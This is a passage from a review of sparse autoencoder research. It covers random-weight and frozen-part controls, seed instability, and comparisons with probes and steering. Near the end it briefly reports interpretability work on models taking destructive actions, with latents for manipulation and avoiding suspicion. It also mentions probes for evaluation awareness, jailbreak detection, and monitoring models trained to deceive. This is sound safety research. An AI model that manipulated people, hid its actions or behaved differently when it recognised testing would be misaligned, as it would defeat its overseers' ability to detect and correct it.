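Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report what looks like the opposite. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions of each model with random weights, some of which kept the original token embeddings. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then predicted from each description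 whether marked tokens in a passage made the latent fire.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. In another control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The latents in this control scored close to chance.

The noise control suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, a given token always enters as the same vector, so its identity is still there to find in later layers. One latent in layer 4 of an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "papers", which is about as easy to describe as a latent can be. Random layers also preserve sparse structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

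$$W x = \sum_i f_i \, (W w_i)$$

which has the same strengths $f_i$ along new directions. In toy experiments, a random MLP even made its input look sparser, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

To separate simple latents from abstract ones, the study used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that fires on one token has entropy 0, and one that divides its activity equally among 20 tokens has entropy $\ln 20$, or about 3. The average entropy rose with depth in trained models. In random models it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. The more tokens a random network's latent fired on, the worse its description usually worked. Only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

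The two studies largely agree about what a random network contains. Bricken and colleagues inspected the latents directly and set the single-token ones aside, while Heap and colleagues averaged a score that is higher for such latents. Model size also matters, because in the smallest Pythia models the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The average autointerpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. This objection is much weaker for a latent like the one for Arabic script, because its effect on the output is independent evidence for its label.

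### Dictionaries with random parts

In their 2024 paper on JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already scored an autoencoder with random weights, and its descriptions worked clearly better than chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the idea further by fixing one part of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions never change, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
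- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that make latents fire stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

An ordinary trained dictionary should easily beat all of these controls on a test that measures whether training has found the right directions. The results below are for JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 latents, an L0 of 160 and 500 million training tokens. Each number is an average over three random starts. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

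| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.789 | 0.578 | 0.609 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.635 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.843 | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.747 |
| RAVEL (editing one fact) | 0.722 | 0.739 | 0.551 | 0.623 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured automated interpretability in a single run. A soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.88 and a fully trained one scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

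No single baseline matches trained autoencoders on every test, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines perform as well. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but does badly on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. When probing uses five latents, the trained dictionary beats all three baselines. Across three layers of two language models, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each average came from only three runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as trained dictionaries.

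The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature unrelated to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still move a direction much closer to a feature than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is practically zero, but a latent doesn't need to get that close to be useful for editing.

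A tighter limit answers part of this objection. When they required a similarity of 0.95, which caps the learned part at about 0.31, a BatchTopK dictionary still scored 0.681 on RAVEL, compared with 0.720 for the fully trained one. Explained variance fell much further, from 0.852 to 0.691. The RAVEL score did change when Chanin shuffled the decoder, as described in the previous section, so RAVEL can detect directions that are badly wrong. It seems much less able to distinguish good directions from mediocre ones.

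Probing can produce fairly good scores by chance because it searches all 74,000 latents for the one that best separates two groups of texts. Probing and automated interpretability test only the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the more informative control for both, and it did worse.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders. This seems right, because the trained dictionaries usually scored better, but on some tests the margin was so small that a good score is almost no evidence that the directions are correct.

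### Known features in a crowded space

They also tried to recover known features from synthetic activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic test, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

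This is a harder problem than most earlier synthetic tests. If 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, reading one of them with a dot product picks up interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. By the same estimate, 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would cause interference of only 0.26. But difficulty can't fully explain the other methods' failures. TopK solved the first version with the same kind of encoder, so the others must have failed in training.

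This evidence is not a good reason to choose TopK for language models. Its frozen versions also stayed close to the trained one on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that its success depends on the simplified data. As in the earlier synthetic tests, an autoencoder could reconstruct activations well even when its directions were wrong.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

If autoencoders find a language model's true features, two training runs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

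The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first paired latents across dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

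Only 42% of latents were shared across seeds. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew and as more latents fired per token, and it increased with longer training. Gated and ReLU autoencoders, which both use an L1 penalty, shared more latents across seeds than TopK ones did.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have been missing from all eight. So the chances must vary widely, with some latents appearing in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

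Latents shared by more runs tended to have better descriptions, but some unmatched latents also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary would probably never have seen the first latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

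### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

When a latent doesn't reappear in a second dictionary, that dictionary has either missed that part of the activations or represented it with different directions. To investigate this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

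The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. On average, the unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity.

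Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, they occupied similar regions. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main dimensions did. A synthetic test showed how this can happen. It used 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a latent in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, so each run learned a different set.

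This explanation is reasonable and fits the earlier finding that very frequent latents change between runs while their subspace stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that all unstable latents in real models arise this way. The unstable latents also effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, so knowing that a latent lies in their shared region does little to narrow down its meaning.

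The method of training matters a good deal:

| Method | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At the same explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK, an advantage that reconstruction curves don't show. The L1 autoencoders were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst.

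A latent that reappears in 95 runs could still be wrong, for example by failing to activate on lions. Absorption and the mixing caused by a low L0 both lower the training loss, so training pushes every run toward the same mistake.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automated descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. The drop is a little surprising if random networks mostly produce single-token latents, which should be easy to find again. Different runs may have picked different tokens, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each dictionary had only 16,384 latents. Agreement across seeds still distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the description scores might not have done.

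The stable latents from several runs can be combined into a new dictionary. The researchers pooled latents from different runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and performed comparably on SAEBench.

### Does more data help?

When Gerasimov and colleagues extended their TopK runs to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that stopping training too early does not explain all of the instability.

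Ghosh and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using the same pairing method and the same cut-off of 0.7 as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched was:

| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
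| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The matches kept increasing even though reconstruction had nearly levelled off and most other benchmark scores did not improve steadily with more data.

At 5 million activations, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, but this is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature when their similarity is low. In one such ReLU pair, the small dictionary's latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

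Even the figures in the table may overstate the agreement between runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably began from the same initial weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay close to their starting points long after reconstruction has nearly levelled off. Two runs with the same initial weights could therefore agree partly because their decoder directions have changed little during training.

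More data also can't guarantee that dictionaries will agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same directions if the training loss has only one best set of directions and training finds it. The plane example has more than one best set, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that training often ends in different local optima.

### What survives, and what to run

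These controls support the claim that some latents stand for one thing. Trained networks produce latents that respond to many different tokens and still fit a single description, while random networks produced few. Some of these latents also reappear when the language model itself is retrained. When Bricken and colleagues matched latents between two separately trained models, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

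Depending on the model and method, a large share of a dictionary's features can change with the random seed, so the dictionary cannot be taken as a list of the model's features. A high average score for readability or probing also does not show that training has found the right directions, because dictionaries with random parts score nearly as high.

Before relying on a dictionary, it's worth running these checks:

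1. Train the same autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Compare the description scores only among latents that fire on many different tokens, because single-token latents will do well in both.
2. Train one version with a frozen decoder and one with a frozen encoder, and put them through every test that the real dictionary has to pass. If the real dictionary doesn't clearly win a test, ignore that test when judging it.
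3. Train at least two more dictionaries with new seeds and record which latents reappear. A few runs are enough to spot the extremes. A latent with a 95% chance of reappearing will be in both new runs about 90% of the time, while one with a 5% chance will be in both only 0.25% of the time.
4. Start with the latents that contribute most on the text of interest, which, as Zhang and Wang found, tend to be less readable than the rest.
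5. Ablate any latent that an argument depends on, and check that the effect on the output fits its label. If the latent doesn't reappear across seeds, treat its label as a description of that one dictionary.

The first three steps take five extra training runs. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' runs took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics card, so these five would take roughly 60 hours for one layer of a small model.

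The last two checks still take little compute for someone who has downloaded a dictionary, but agreement between published dictionaries can be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which may partly explain why a latent appears in two neighbouring layers.

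## Using latents for detection and steering, against simpler methods

A dictionary that changes from run to run could still be useful if its latents helped people do something better than they could without it. People most often use latents to detect a concept in a model's activations or to steer the model towards one. Simpler methods can do both without a dictionary, and comparisons with them in 2025 considerably reduced enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders.

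### Two ways to build a detector

Suppose someone wants to know whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. They label some examples, run them through the model and save an activation from each. A linear probe is a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, usually found by logistic regression, for which $w \cdot x + b$ is high on harmful requests and low on the others. An even simpler method uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups as the direction:

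$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

To use a dictionary, they encode the same activations with it, choose the few latents whose average values differ most between the groups, and fit a logistic regression on only those latents.

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They may still help by ruling out bad directions. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so with only 20 labelled examples, a huge number of directions separate the groups perfectly, and many of these fail on new text. If the concept has its own latent, a classifier restricted to a few latents has far fewer of these bad directions to choose from.

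Neither kind of detector shows that the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, because the stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks to test whether latents have this advantage. The tasks ranged from recognising the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The latent classifiers used 16 or 128 latents from the Gemma Scope dictionaries with the highest L0 available, which gave the best probing results. The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a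 random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

With so many tasks and dictionaries, latents would sometimes outperform other methods by chance, so the researchers simulated a practitioner choosing from five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picked the method with the best AUC on validation data before seeing its AUC on separate test data. The researchers then repeated this with latent classifiers as additional options. If latents are useful, the average test AUC should rise.

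With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose latents on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in three ways:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of the examples positive.
- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels corrupted.

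Corrupted labels would also mislead the practitioner in choosing a method, so for the third condition the study compared logistic regression with a single classifier of 128 latents. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting of the three conditions, even though the practitioner chose them for as many as 40 tasks.

Latents also generalised worse when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A latent's narrowness can make it easy to label but also make it a poor detector. The ordinary probe could combine any directions that separated the two groups.

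### How the early wins disappeared

An earlier Anthropic study found latents slightly better than ordinary probes on a biology task. The study used each latent's highest value in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a sample of their tasks, the share of tasks where latents did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the ordinary probe was still reading only the last token. They gave it access to the whole text with an attention probe, which scores a passage by

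$$\sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

The learned direction $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what information the probe extracts from it. When this probe was added to the baselines, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly reports that, throughout the project, promising results for latents disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline.

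One latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A vote among three large language models suggested that 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels were wrong. Here too, an ordinary probe flagged the same kind of mislabelled sentence. On sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the latent agreed with the vote more often than the probe did, but this comparison favours weak classifiers. Random guessing would match the vote on half of these sentences, while a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would match it on none.

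### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues had expected latents to work best on unfamiliar text, where an ordinary probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training data. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests, some combined with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the detectors on other datasets that included new jailbreaks and harmless instructions applied to harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

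The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, and they did well on similar test examples but clearly worse on the new data. The team suspected that it had trained its dictionaries on too little real conversation, so it trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments don't test the dictionary. He argued that even if latents matched a model's concepts perfectly, a classifier using only a few of them might not generalise better than one using the whole activation. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents' descriptions and exclude latents that shouldn't matter. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar, using OpenAI's o1 model instead of a person. This raised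 the AUC on changed text by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, far less than the AUC had dropped when the text changed.

Marks is right about the classifiers with few latents, but his objection doesn't apply to another of Smith and colleagues' results. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents involved, and this probe also did significantly worse on the new data. The dictionary had therefore lost information about harmful intent.

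The team announced in 2025 that it would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads it, told Marks that the probing result was only one reason. Other attempts at practical tasks had also failed, including one to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Faults such as absorption and low sensitivity had accumulated, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that good uses should be easier to find if dictionaries were a large advance.

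Smith and colleagues still recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour. They wanted further research to address known faults, as Matryoshka training does, rather than pursue small gains in reconstruction. Their evidence overlaps with that of Kantamneni and colleagues. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both projects, which relied mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

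### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

When we steer with a dictionary, $d$ is a latent's decoder direction, so the method is a practical version of the pinning experiments on the Arabic latent. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Simpler methods are to use a difference of means as $d$, or to ask for the concept in the prompt without changing the activations.

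*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote text containing each concept, which gave the supervised methods 144 labelled training examples per concept.

To test steering, they had the models answer ordinary instructions and asked another language model to rate each answer. It gave 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with a zero on anything scores 0. The averages over the four layers were:

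| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both uses) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

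Much of the latents' poor performance at detection comes from their labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Using the labelled examples to choose a latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often had a better latent for the concept than the one labelled with it. But a classifier that only counts words scored almost as high, at 0.914.

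The latents chosen with examples detected better than the others but steered no better. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than both sets of latents. A direction that separates two groups of texts does not necessarily affect the model's later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that a description of a latent's inputs poorly predicts the latent's effects.

The difference of means beat latents only slightly in absolute terms, and both were far behind prompting. Most other ways of steering with a single direction did nearly as badly as sparse autoencoders in *AxBench*, although its title singles out sparse autoencoders. The exception was ReFT-r1, which the same team developed.

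### Choosing latents by human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that bad labels had made latents look worse than they are. They took new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and found the tag this share best predicts. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site.

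At several sites in Gemma 2 9B, latents chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model. That is well above the published scores for latents and for the difference of means, though prompting still did better.

This comparison can't fully support the subtitle, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA or the difference of means on their own concepts, and the published scores come from different layers. Their concepts were probably easier too, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the old labels. Most importantly, they kept only the tags that had a well-matched latent, so their result covers the concepts a dictionary handles best rather than a broad list like the one *AxBench* tests.

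Their most persuasive experiment avoids these problems. They compared their chosen latents with random ones, using the old published labels for both. The chosen latents steered better, even without the step that selects for an effect on the output. Latents that closely match human topics therefore tend to influence what the model writes, so a minority may be useful even though average scores are poor. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and consider it more useful for checking what a latent means than for products.

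In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that partly suppressing a concept through latents gave more precise control than intervening on the base model without a dictionary. The comparison didn't include prompting, so it doesn't settle the dispute with *AxBench*.

### Matching with rare latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) reports a task on which latents clearly beat the raw activation, but only after one adjustment. The task is to match items that two systems write differently, such as a class called "trainstation" in one database and "RailwayStation" in another. The researchers run each item through a language model with some context, average the latent values over the item's tokens, and find the item in the other system with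 the most similar averages.

Used directly, the latents were no help. They did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons on Gemma 2 9B and were ahead by at most 0.012 in the rest. The adjustment multiplies each latent by a weight that search engines have long applied to words:

$$\log \frac{N}{1 + n_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items and $n_i$ is the number on which latent $i$ fires. Among 1,000 items, a latent that fires on 999 gets a weight of 0, and one that fires on nine gets 4.6. With these weights, latents beat raw activations on all 12 tasks with Gemma 2 9B and on all but one with Llama 3.1 8B.

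The largest gain came from matching mathematical statements in the proof language Lean 4 to the same statements in another, Metamath. The score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so 1 is perfect:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.210 |
| Latents without weights | 0.095 |
| Random dictionary with weights | 0.146 |
| Best method that compares only the text | 0.615 |
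| Latents with weights | 0.661 |

The random dictionary scored below the raw activations on every task, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation. Applying similar corrections to the raw activations also helped less than using the weighted latents on most tasks. In the table, the weighted latents score three times as high as the raw activations but only slightly higher than a comparison of the text itself. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained specifically for search, outperformed them on eight of the measures.

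The result is consistent with the earlier findings on latents that fire very often and are hard to interpret. In a sum over all latents, a few of these can outweigh the more specific ones. The weighting removes the frequent latents without retraining the dictionary, and anyone who compares texts by their latents can try it.

### Finding what nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results are a poor guide to the method's value because, in probing and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it or ask for it in a prompt, so simpler methods are strong competitors. *Position* argues that a dictionary is more useful for discovering concepts the researcher hasn't already identified.

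Their main example is a study of news headlines by Movva and colleagues. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors that each summarise a headline, then selected the latents that best predicted how many readers a headline attracted. A language model described these latents, and the descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

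Peng and colleagues also explain why a latent's faults do less harm here. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. An animal latent that misses lions would detect animals poorly, but it could still suggest that headlines about animals do well, and researchers could then test that idea on the labelled data.

This argument is convincing about where to look for uses, but Movva is an author of both papers, so the team is partly judging its own method. Other methods can also work for discovery. Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for latents in an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective.

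He also doubts that most of the value comes from discovery. He is more interested in cases where people can name the concept but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to gather examples that separate a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks a person believes. An ordinary probe would need such examples, but a latent for the right concept, if a dictionary had one, could be used without them.

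Laboratories have documented some discoveries made with latents. For example, Smith and colleagues used latents to find that the harmful and harmless requests in their training data differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A detector could have scored well by relying on the brackets, so they removed the differences. Removing them slightly favoured the ordinary probe in the later comparison, because the probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. They think they could have found the problem without a sparse autoencoder, given more time.

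A case from Anthropic, which Peng and colleagues also cite, revealed something about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a Claude model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Right after the first line, before the model had written any of the second, a latent for "rabbit" and one for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. The model had apparently planned its rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed these latents supported this. (The study used transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.)

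### What laboratories use now

Anthropic has kept training dictionaries on its main models, and in October 2025 it described latents in Claude models that fire on eyes in prose, in faces made of punctuation marks and in the code for drawings. When the researchers moved the code for a cartoon dog's mouth away from the code for its eyes, a latent for mouths fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. Latents that promote a word, such as "smile", steered the drawings better than latents that respond to it, which again shows that what activates a latent can differ from what it makes the model produce.

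The same update starts each latent from a randomly chosen activation mixed with some noise, instead of from noise alone. For a dictionary of 524,000 latents on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, this lowered L0 by about 17% and squared error by about 4%.

Anthropic also uses latents to examine models before release. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, covers the internal representations behind destructive actions and the role of features for "transgressive action". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, the dictionary came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradients to find the latents that mattered causally, including ones for strategic manipulation, guilt over wrongdoing and avoiding suspicion. This is closer to discovery than to detection, because the researchers start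 with a worrying action and look for the concepts that were active.

Researchers also do much of this detection and steering with simpler tools than sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes probes for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) and experiments that suppress it by changing activations. Prompting is less effective here, since telling a model that it isn't being tested may only make it suspicious. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) cites this work as a case where simple steering proved more effective than complex methods.

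His team at Google DeepMind now chooses projects it can check on tasks tied to a specific safety goal, and no longer aims to understand a model completely. When it made dictionaries a lower priority, it planned to study how training changes a model, models that others had deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It also saw linear probes as a way to monitor deployed models for unsafe behaviour that takes little compute. Google DeepMind still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models received a public set in 2026. Outside researchers therefore have more dictionaries to work with than before the negative results.
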